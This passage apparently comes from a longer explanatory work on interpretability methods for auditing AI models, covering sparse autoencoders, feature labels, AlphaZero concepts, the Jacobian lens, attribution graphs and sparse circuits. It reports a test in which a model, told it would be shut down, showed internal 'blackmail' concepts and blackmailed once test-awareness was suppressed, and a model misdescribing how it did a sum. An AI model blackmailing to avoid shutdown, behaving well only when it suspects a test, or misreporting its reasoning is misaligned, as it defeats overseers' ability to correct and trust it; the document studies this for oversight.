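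The model also has about 101,000 concepts that it learned without names. When it writes, it gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, which divides exactly into three parts:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to a score. The named ones would just meet Ramaswamy and colleagues' limit, but only for one token. At the pace of their 32-concept group, reading the named concepts behind a 100-token answer would take about 77 minutes. Madsen and colleagues add up each concept's contributions over a passage and rank the concepts by total. This ranking is much quicker to read, but a fault far down it would be as easy to miss as one below the top six in Caruana's hospital model.

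To check the names, Madsen and colleagues took 100 concepts and showed people only the words most typical of each. In 55% of responses, people found a recognisable concept in the words, and in 17% they found the words incoherent or noisy. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, the language model's names scored 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted the words, compared with 3.50 for names that people had written. These results are good evidence that many of the names make sense, but weaker evidence about what the model uses each concept for, because the words came from the training text and not from the model's activity.

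Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that leakage could make a name incomplete, as when a "sports" concept also encodes gender. The arithmetic would correctly predict the effect of turning the concept down, but the name would reflect only part of the reason. To discourage leakage, they sometimes replaced the model's concept scores with the correct labels during training. They had to phase this out before training ended, since nobody supplies correct labels when the model is in use.

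The concepts also come just before the model's final layer. An auditor can see that "state elections" raised the score of a certain word, but not how the billions of weights before that point classified the passage as being about state elections. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

To measure how much of each score the concepts account for, they add the sizes of the named, unnamed and remainder parts, ignoring plus and minus signs, and calculate the share that is not remainder. After the second stage of training, this share averaged 87.6%, so 12.4% ran through neither kind of concept. However, the figure counts named and unnamed concepts together. With a remainder of 1, the share would be 87.5% whether the named part were 6 and the unnamed part 1, or the named part 1 and the unnamed part 6.

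Removing the remainder would raise the share to 100% by definition. Madsen and colleagues tried this on a smaller model and decided that it lost too much capability. The 100% would still include unnamed concepts, and the model has three times as many of these as named ones.

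## Learned features that nobody has named

Steerling-8B is unusual in having named concepts. Naming an ordinary language model's neurons one by one would not name its concepts, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This may partly explain why one neuron in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study got the label "pool table" from one set of photographs and "horse" from another.

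### More features than neurons

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a lending network has two neurons and represents three features as directions: missed payment as (1, 0), seasonal income as (−0.5, 0.87), and new account as (−0.5, −0.87). To detect a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the results, and treats a negative total as zero.

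| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Missed payment detected | Seasonal income detected | New account detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Seasonal income | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Missed payment and seasonal income | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature present, the next layer gets the right answer. With two, it detects both at half strength, and with all three they cancel out. The arrangement works only if the features rarely occur together. The neurons also have no individual meanings, since neuron 1 responds to all three features.

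Larger networks can store far more features than they have neurons, as long as few features are active at once. With 4,096 neurons, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. If 25 other features are active at full strength, they disturb the measurement of any one feature by about √25 × 0.016, or 0.08, which is small enough to ignore. If 1,000 are active, the disturbance is about 0.5.

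A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. Its encoder turns the network's activity at one layer, x, into a long list of feature strengths, f, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are numbers that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed at one. Training looks for the lowest value of

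loss = (sum of squared differences between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the strengths in f).

The first part penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features or strong ones. As with the rule lists, λ sets the penalty for complexity and so determines what is left out. If a feature has true strength a and does not overlap with any other, recording it at strength f adds a penalty of (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f = a − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, a feature of strength 1 appears at 0.9, and a feature of strength 0.08 does not appear at all, even if the network's answer depends heavily on it.

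Some newer designs drop this penalty and keep only the strongest few features, or only those above a threshold. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that these designs assume a feature is rarely both weak and important, and that any sparse autoencoder assumes features are directions and few are active at once. The contents of the dictionary depend on these assumptions, and an auditor looking for a weak but decisive cue has reason to doubt that weak features are rarely important.

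The size of the dictionary also affects which features it contains. Suppose a missed mortgage payment activates a "missed payment" direction at strength 1 and a "mortgage" direction, at right angles to it, at 0.5. Recording the two separately gives a total strength of 1.5. A single entry pointing along their sum would record both at a strength of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. Training penalises total strength, so a dictionary with entries to spare will tend to split "missed payment" into missed mortgage payments, missed card payments and so on. The general entry may then fail to activate for mortgages, and an auditor who tested only that entry would wrongly conclude that the network had not represented the missed payment.

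For the same reason, nobody can simply count a network's features. A dictionary ten times as large may contain finer distinctions and features that the smaller one missed, but it still won't reconstruct the activity exactly. The difference between the activity x and its reconstruction x̂ doesn't belong to any feature, so it contains nothing to label.

### Labels written by another model

Suppose the bank uses a language model to sort letters from customers, and an auditor opens the page for feature 20,418. The page shows the feature's number, a chart of how often and how strongly it is active, and passages from a large text collection, with the words that activated it highlighted. In the strongest examples, the highlighted words are "until the season starts", "once the boats go out again" and "after the harvest". The page may also list words that the feature makes the model more likely to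 write, but finding which other features activated it takes a separate investigation.

The auditor might call this feature "seasonal work". To label a whole dictionary, researchers give the same examples to a language model and ask it for a short description. They then test the label by giving it to a model, along with new passages, some of which activate the feature and some of which do not. If the model can tell from the label which passages are which, the label gets a high score. (Another approach is to train a model to answer questions about the activity itself.)

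The score depends heavily on which passages are in the test. Feature 20,418 might respond to any promise to pay after some future event, including "when my divorce is settled". If the test uses only the strongest examples, and these are mostly about fishing and farming, the label "seasonal work" will score well. Including weaker examples would expose the mistake. The difference matters to a bank because penalising seasonal workers is a different fault from penalising vague promises.

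A label for a rare feature can also do well on a test and still mostly match the wrong passages. Suppose a label matches 80% of the passages that activate a feature and 10% of those that don't. On a test with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 85%. But if only one passage in 1,000 activates the feature, then among a million passages the label will match 800 that activate it and 99,900 that don't. Fewer than 1% of the matching passages will activate the feature, so an auditor who used the label to find affected letters would mostly read unaffected ones.

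Automatic labelling is attractive mainly because it saves time. Dictionaries for large language models can run to tens of millions of features. At one minute per feature, a dictionary of 34 million would take about 567,000 hours to read, or 280 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. Even Steerling-8B's 101,000 unnamed concepts would take that person about ten months. The limit is time rather than cognitive capacity, because reading at this rate would take just as long even if every entry were perfectly clear.

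An auditor can still estimate the share of bad labels to within about three percentage points by spending 17 hours on 1,000 randomly chosen features. But if that share is 10%, the large dictionary has 3.4 million badly labelled features, and the auditor cannot tell from the sample which ones they are. An auditor is likely to search the labels for words such as "ethnicity" or "neighbourhood", and that search will miss any relevant feature whose label is wrong or too vague.

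### Concepts without a word

A label may be bad because the labelling model did a poor job, or because no short phrase fits the feature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the worst case an alien concept, which is one that the model relies on but nobody can translate into terms people understand, even with effort and good explanations. A concept that people do not have yet is not alien in this sense, since they may be able to learn it.

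The "no alien concepts" conjecture holds that neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi restate it as the principle of explanatory optimism. In the strong version, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence of the relevant kind, and in the weak version they can understand most of it. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and people may similarly be able to understand any explanation, given enough time, notes and tools.

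Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no arguments for the principle. They present it as something interpretability researchers have to assume, and leave even the definition of the class of intelligences it covers to later work. The principle would be less reassuring to an auditor than it sounds, because "given enough time" ignores the 280 years and "most of the behaviour" may not include the fault. It would also be hard to refute, since even if every attempt to explain a concept failed, a better explanation might still be possible.

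Some evidence suggests that people and machines share many concepts. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity of its network. But they found those concepts by looking for them, so the result doesn't show how much else the network had learned.

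### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In a later paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

They began with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activity that separated the two, using as few neurons as they could:

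minimise the sum of the absolute values in v, such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step.

Here z⁺ is the network's activity along the chosen line and z⁻ is its activity along a worse one. The condition means the concept is always at least as strong in the chosen line as in the worse one. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

Most directions found in this way are old ideas or apply to a single position, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they tested whether they could teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving it. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Then they kept only the concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

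Each grandmaster then worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
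|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

(The paper gives the last gain as 6%, which would be right if the final test had also had 16 puzzles.) Overall, the grandmasters' accuracy rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The eight gains, three ties and two losses add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, so the ordinary standard error across concepts cannot be much below 0.3. The gain would still probably not be pure chance, but the evidence for it is considerably weaker than a standard error of 0.12 would imply.

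It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible. They ruled out a similar explanation for the earlier version of AlphaZero by also training it on random positions, from which it learned less. A comparable test for the grandmasters would have taught some of them one concept and tested them on another.

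One of the puzzles shows what a new concept can be like. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had suggested. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and slowly build an attack. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, but the grandmaster did not think of combining the two here.

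On this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four. Yet Schut and colleagues admit that what its puzzles have in common is not immediately clear, and they warn that any description may oversimplify. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes cases where a grandmaster mentioned AlphaZero's move but did not choose it. Some of the gap between grandmasters and AlphaZero may therefore come from how players weigh ideas they already have.

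The study is encouraging about the vocabulary gap, because it suggests that people can learn some of the concepts they lack. Experts may learn to use one from a handful of examples before anybody can put it into words. Once they know it well, it should take up one place in memory, like any other chunk. But an auditor has to judge a concept as well as use it. The grandmasters got a point for agreeing with AlphaZero, which makes sense because AlphaZero is better at chess than they are. An auditor who learned to predict which applicants a bank's network would refuse might only have learned to share its bias.

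The study also provides little evidence about learning concepts in bulk. Nobody had to learn more than four, or to combine them, and the filters had already selected concepts that were easy to pass on. If 1% of the 34 million features were new to people but teachable, and each took an hour to learn, one person would need 170 working years to learn them all, and would meet most of them too rarely to remember them.

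### The case for new words

The grandmasters didn't need names for the concepts, but people usually need a name to discuss one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that researchers should coin new words for machine concepts. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts look alike. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment" with a small M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

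This advice applies to automatic labels. An auditor who sees a feature labelled "seasonal work" may think they already know what it means and stop investigating, which wouldn't happen if it were called "Feature 20,418".

Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any new concept by combining existing words, but say that long descriptions get in the way of communication. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time, and they could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Their claim is more modest than their title, because if a paragraph of ordinary English can convey a concept, people can understand it with their existing vocabulary. The new word saves time and room in memory.

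A new word saves time only if people use it often enough. In the experiments about aliens, made-up names slowed people down when they appeared only twice after being defined. If a new word takes ten minutes to learn and saves twenty seconds per use, people need to use it thirty times to make up the learning time. Learning it may be worthwhile for a concept that runs through a whole audit, but few of the features in a dictionary of millions will come up thirty times. Hewitt and colleagues similarly say that new words survive only if they are useful in many settings.

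They also built a few new words to show that the idea could work. They added each word to the vocabulary of Gemma, Google's language model, and trained only the list of numbers that represents it. The training data consisted of prompts containing the word, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

One new word was meant to make Gemma's answers more varied. Without it, Gemma nearly always picked 5 or 7 when researchers repeatedly asked for a whole number from 1 to 9, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. With the new word, Gemma's guesses varied much more. Another word made Gemma far more likely to write answers of a requested length.

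Those two words conveyed human ideas to the model. Only the third conveyed an idea from the model to people, which is what an auditor needs. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word to stand for whatever the high-scoring answers had in common. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. It refused to give a recipe when asked for one that was "extremely not" good, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. On average, it gave the "extremely" good answers 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not" good ones 3.2.

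The refusal is a small discovery about what Gemma rates badly, and the new word made it easy to find. But the researchers chose to ask about quality, a concept people already have, and they worked out the word's meaning by reading the answers themselves. They did not test whether the word helped other people understand the model better. They also say that new words do not solve the problem of faithfulness, though they offer a practical test of whether people can use a word to get the results they want.

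### What a language model can put into words

People might need fewer new words if a model could report its own concepts in ordinary language. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) investigates which parts of a model's internal activity it can put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, compares these parts to the small share of brain activity that people can describe and deliberately use.

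Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. They calculate how a slight change in the activity at one layer would affect the final layer, both at that point in the text and later on, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in final layer ÷ change in this layer).

For any pattern of activity, combining J with the model's usual way of turning its final layer into words gives a ranked list of the words the pattern makes the model more likely to produce. Averaging over many prompts separates what the model could produce in general from what it is about to produce.

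When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared on the list just before the model answered "soccer". When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", it answered "rugby". To check that these directions mattered more than others, they split the model's full internal pattern for a concept into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it put the new answer among the model's top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder at the same strength.

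The weak version of explanatory optimism has a problem if "most" of a model's behaviour means most of the variance, a measure that Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention. Someone who had explained 93% of the variance but not the remaining 7% would have missed nearly everything that determined the model's answer.

At any one point, about 25 word directions were active. They never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's overall activity, and only a small fraction of sparse autoencoder features lined up with them. Most of the other features handled grammar and bookkeeping, such as tracking position in a text. So a feature without a good label may do a routine job that people have never needed to name, rather than represent an exotic idea.

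The word lists also show a limit that resembles the human one. When Sonnet 4.5 processed a list of unrelated words, only about six were on its internal list at any moment, and earlier ones dropped out. When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including animals the model had not yet reached. This looks like chunking, but the figure of six depends on Gurnee and colleagues counting only the top 25 words, so its similarity to Cowan's four may be a coincidence.

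The lists can be useful in an audit. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before it had written anything, "leverage", "blackmail", "fake" and "fictional" all appeared on the internal lists. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but when the researchers removed the directions for words about tests and fiction, it did so in 13. An auditor who saw only the model's answers would have had no sign that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising a test.

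Reading the lists in full takes time, even though every entry is a familiar word. The researchers sampled 25 layers, and the lists were informative in about 14 of them. With 25 words for each token in each of those 14 layers, a 500-token prompt produces 175,000 words, though many would be repeats. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take about 12 hours.

The lens also cannot show an alien concept directly, because it has directions only for tokens in the model's vocabulary. A concept with no word could at best appear as several related words. Covering longer phrases requires extending the method.

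Even familiar concepts may be missing from the lists while the model is using them. In one passage where the next word had to be an adjective, the model supplied one, but "adjective" appeared on its internal lists only when the researchers had asked about the part of speech. When they suppressed the word directions altogether, the model could no longer answer questions that required several steps of silent reasoning, but it could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and whether a sentence was grammatical. If the bank's model uses a similarly quick classification to mark down letters from one neighbourhood, the auditor could read all 175,000 words and find no mention of it.

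## Tracing a computation through learned features

Even a complete list of the concepts active inside a model would not show how they led to its answer. Suppose "seasonal work", "missed payment" and "polite" are all active when the bank's language model reads a customer's letter and recommends a refusal. The auditor still has to find out which of them contributed, and how. An attribution graph is a diagram that shows, for a single prompt, which learned features influenced other features and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for making these graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024.

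### Building the graph

A language model such as Haiku has attention layers, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each token. To make the neurons' computation understandable, Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and predicts the neurons' output from their input. Its features can therefore replace the neurons in the calculation. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token.

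The replacement is only a rough copy. When the researchers ran one in place of the neurons of an 18-layer research model, it chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but without high confidence. To get a closer match, they make a corrected copy for each prompt. They add back everything the features failed to reproduce, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, at the original model's values. The corrected copy always gives the original's output on that prompt, but may compute it differently.

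With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence = strength of the first feature × weight of the connection.

Suppose a "seasonal work" feature has a strength of 2 and a connection of 0.4 to a "risky borrower" feature, so it contributes 0.8. A "missed payment" feature contributes 0.5, and an error node contributes −0.1. The total is 1.2. If this total is above the "risky borrower" threshold, that feature is active with a strength of 1.2. The graph consists of a sum like this for every active feature.

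Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program prunes the graph. It ignores plus and minus signs and works out each input's share of the total. "Seasonal work" supplies 0.8 of 1.4, or 57%. If "risky borrower" in turn supplies half the input to the refusal, "seasonal work" is responsible for about 29% of the refusal by this route. The program adds up the routes of every length:

total influence = A + A² + A³ + …,

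where A is the table of shares, A² covers routes with two links, and so on. It keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then removes weak links. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the links, which can still mean hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it completed it with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model had first worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had memorised the answer.

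The prompt is about ten tokens long. At Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, the graph would start with about 2,350 features, and the usual tenfold cut would leave about 235. The researchers read examples of text that activated the features and sorted them by hand into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In the diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and the two paths meet at "say Austin".

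The diagram describes the copy, so the researchers tested its accuracy on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. When they ran the original prompt with those features substituted for the Texas ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

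The swap is good evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not lead to Sacramento. It does not show that this is the only route. The graph also contains direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to reason in two steps and take a shortcut at the same time. A late feature also makes "Austin" less likely when it is the probable next word. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence.

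Changing one feature is almost bound to affect the features directly connected to it, because the test uses the same connections and fixed attention as the graph. These effects inside the model are therefore weaker evidence than they look, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features well below zero, instead of switching them off, to change the output, and they usually reported the layer where the effect was largest. In a broader check on 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. The graph's predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

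### Cutting the graph to fit the reader

In another prompt, the model had to finish an acronym for "The International Advanced Security Group". Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for this prompt to four sizes. Completeness is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features still in the graph.

| Share of influence kept | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
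| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% (the default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 makes it much easier to read but loses a third of its completeness. The researchers describe their default as arbitrary. They chose it by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret, so the graph's size reflects what people can read as well as what the model did.

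Pruning can remove the influence an auditor most needs to see. Suppose an applicant needs 10 points, the other features together give her 10.2, and a feature for her neighbourhood takes away 0.3. The neighbourhood feature decides the case but accounts for less than 3% of the total influence, so pruning that keeps only the largest influences, up to 80% of the total, would probably remove it.

Even the table's smallest graph has far more nodes than the four or so chunks a person can hold in mind, but grouping nodes brings the number down to that range. In another acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and forms. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, so the researchers treat the three as one unit. Such a group works as a chunk in Cowan's sense because its label is already familiar. Readers of the Dallas diagram already know what Texas is, whereas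 the made-up names in the alien experiments slowed people down.

Grouping features loses detail, as any chunking does. One of the features grouped as "Texas" responds to law and government in Texas, which doesn't matter for this prompt but could matter a great deal for another. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically and found no method good enough. They say that grouping by hand "is labor-intensive and likely loses information". They also describe it as somewhat subjective, so two auditors could draw different diagrams from the same graph.

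The transcoder also simplifies the computation by replacing long chains of similar features with a single feature, which can act on all later layers. On a prompt containing an analogy about capital cities, this cut the average path from 3.7 links to 2.3. But an alternative transcoder had shown "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other from layer to layer on the same prompt, and this interaction was missing from the shorter graph. If the original model works this way too, the shorter graph is easier to read but less faithful to the model.

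### What each step discards

| Step | What it discards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing neurons with features | Activity that the features do not reproduce | For a scrambled request to write malware, almost every node on the request was an error node, so nobody could trace why the model refused |
| Fixing attention | Why the model drew on one token and not another | For a multiple-choice question, the graph does not explain how the model found the right option |
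| Showing only active features | Features whose silence mattered | The model answers questions about famous people partly because their names suppress its "can't answer" features |
| Pruning | Small influences | The neighbourhood in the example above |
| Grouping | Differences between features in a group | The "Texas" feature for law and government |
| Testing whole groups | What each feature does separately | Suppressing all the "Dallas" features together |

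The graph's failure to explain attention is probably the most awkward gap for an auditor. In the multiple-choice example, the model was asked when the Second World War ended and correctly chose option B, 1945. According to the graph, it answered "B" because a feature for tokens following "(b)" was active. That is true but doesn't help an auditor, because it leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct, which it did through attention. Ameisen and colleagues later found three "correct answer" features by hand but could only conjecture how they worked. If the bank's model picked out one phrase in a long letter as the reason for a refusal, the graph might show that the phrase mattered but not why the model selected it.

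Inactive features are hard to find because an auditor has to suspect a particular one before adding it to the graph, and there are tens of millions to choose from. Comparing two similar prompts helps. The researchers found the suppressed "can't answer" features by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. A fairness auditor could compare two letters that differ only in the applicant's neighbourhood.

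### Hours per prompt

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They developed the method and chose the prompts themselves, and they say the share is hard to quantify precisely. Their published case studies are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding a circuit (the part of a network responsible for a behaviour) takes a few hours of human effort, even when the prompt has only tens of words. The article says that prompts of thousands of words will require better methods and perhaps help from AI. It doesn't say how fast the hours increase with prompt length, but the growth of the graph suggests how much harder the work would become. At Haiku's average number of active features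 per token, a 500-token letter would activate about 117,500 features, 50 times as many as the Dallas prompt, with roughly 2,500 times as many possible links between them. Most of these would be pruned, but the reader would then depend even more on the pruning.

Each graph also explains only one output token. That is enough if the bank's model answers "approve" or "refuse", but a 100-token letter of explanation would need 100 graphs. Suppose an auditor has 400 hours and spends three on each graph, including the failures. The auditor can read about 133 graphs and will understand about 33 decisions, out of the 200,000 the bank made that year. If 1% of decisions contain a certain fault, the chance that at least one of the 33 contains it is about 28%.

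Nobody has measured how much of the computation the final diagrams explain. The largest transcoder for Haiku leaves a reconstruction error of about 22%, and pruning removes more of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the diagrams they draw after grouping, because these often leave out routine parts that the model needs, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about mathematics. Leaving out routine parts is risky in an audit, because a faulty assumption that is active in every case may also look routine.

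When a graph does work, though, it can reveal something nobody was looking for. Anthropic reports that its researchers set out to show that the model did not plan its rhymes. Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before the model started the line ending in "rabbit", and suppressing the "rabbit" feature made it write a line ending in "habit". In another case, the model added 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the answer on one path and computing the last digit on another. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school, which would have misled an auditor who relied on that explanation.

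Outside auditors can use the method too. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making attribution graphs of popular models whose weights are public, and a website for exploring the graphs. Training a new transcoder takes additional computing time, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate at about 210 hours on one high-end AI chip for a model with two billion parameters and about 3,800 hours for one with nine billion.

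### Training a model to be sparse

Researchers can train a model with fewer connections instead of simplifying a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small models that write Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

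The researchers then made up 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity and required a loss of at most 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall accuracy at predicting code. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

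One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and nine connections, and the researchers could describe it almost as a rule set:

1. One channel becomes active at any opening quotation mark.
2. A second channel is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first channel to find the opening mark, and copies the value of the second.
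4. If the value is positive, the model writes a double mark, and if it is negative, a single one.

Unlike an attribution graph, this circuit includes the attention step and covers the whole task rather than one prompt. Gao and colleagues argue that attribution graphs do not fully explain attention and must treat one prompt at a time to give clean results. They credit Kamath and colleagues (2025) with progress on attention but say the results are still not usually simple.

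Studying a second circuit led the researchers to a fault they had not tested for. The model uses this circuit to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text. With two opening brackets in ten tokens, the average is 0.2, and with one it is 0.1. But two brackets in 40 tokens average only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. When the researchers tried longer lists, the model did start to leave out the second bracket. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Few results in this field come closer to what an auditor wants, which is to predict correctly from a mechanism where it will fail.

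Understanding each circuit still took about a researcher-day, and Gao and colleagues studied only three, chosen because they looked simple. Their account of the bracket circuit also leaves out 59 smaller parts. They knew which task to look at, which an auditor searching for an unknown fault would not. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine, and the researchers think someone might be able to work it out without examples of the task. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and they think working that one out without examples would be difficult.

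Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as ordinary models of similar ability. Making a model sparser without making it larger also reduces its ability. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights were more capable and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. As a compromise, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between them. Changing the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark then changed which mark the ordinary model wrote. They suggest using this method only for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, and call their results preliminary.

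A circuit may also match the model on the examples researchers tried but fail on others. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on image models. They used verification software to prove that a network and its circuit would give similar outputs for every input in a continuous range. Circuits that earlier methods had found from samples could stop matching the network after extremely small changes to the input. The new method avoids this within the range it checks. The finding does not transfer directly to language models, because words, unlike pixels, cannot change by tiny amounts, but it is a reason to distrust a circuit that has passed only a few tests.

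Hadad and colleagues also show that a circuit can seem as small as possible even when it contains a smaller one that works. In their example, removing any one of three components makes the circuit fail, but removing a certain two together leaves one component that works on its own. A pruning program that removes components one at a time could stop at three, leaving the reader with two unnecessary components to study. Finding the smallest circuit can be computationally hard.

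*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined single weights in a sparse model for code, a pair of models trained on simple stories (one sparse, one ordinary), and an ordinary language model with about 70 million parameters. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in the ordinary models. This suggests that sparse models are readable beyond a few hand-picked circuits. But these models are small, so the result does not show that the method would work on a model the size of Haiku.

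### A graph and a rule set of the same size

At the speeds people reached in the alien experiments, a set of 27 lending rules would add less than two minutes to the time needed to answer a question. The acronym graph has 27 nodes, and a person can also follow it step by step, but each node may add up many positive and negative influences, while a lending rule usually checks one or two conditions.

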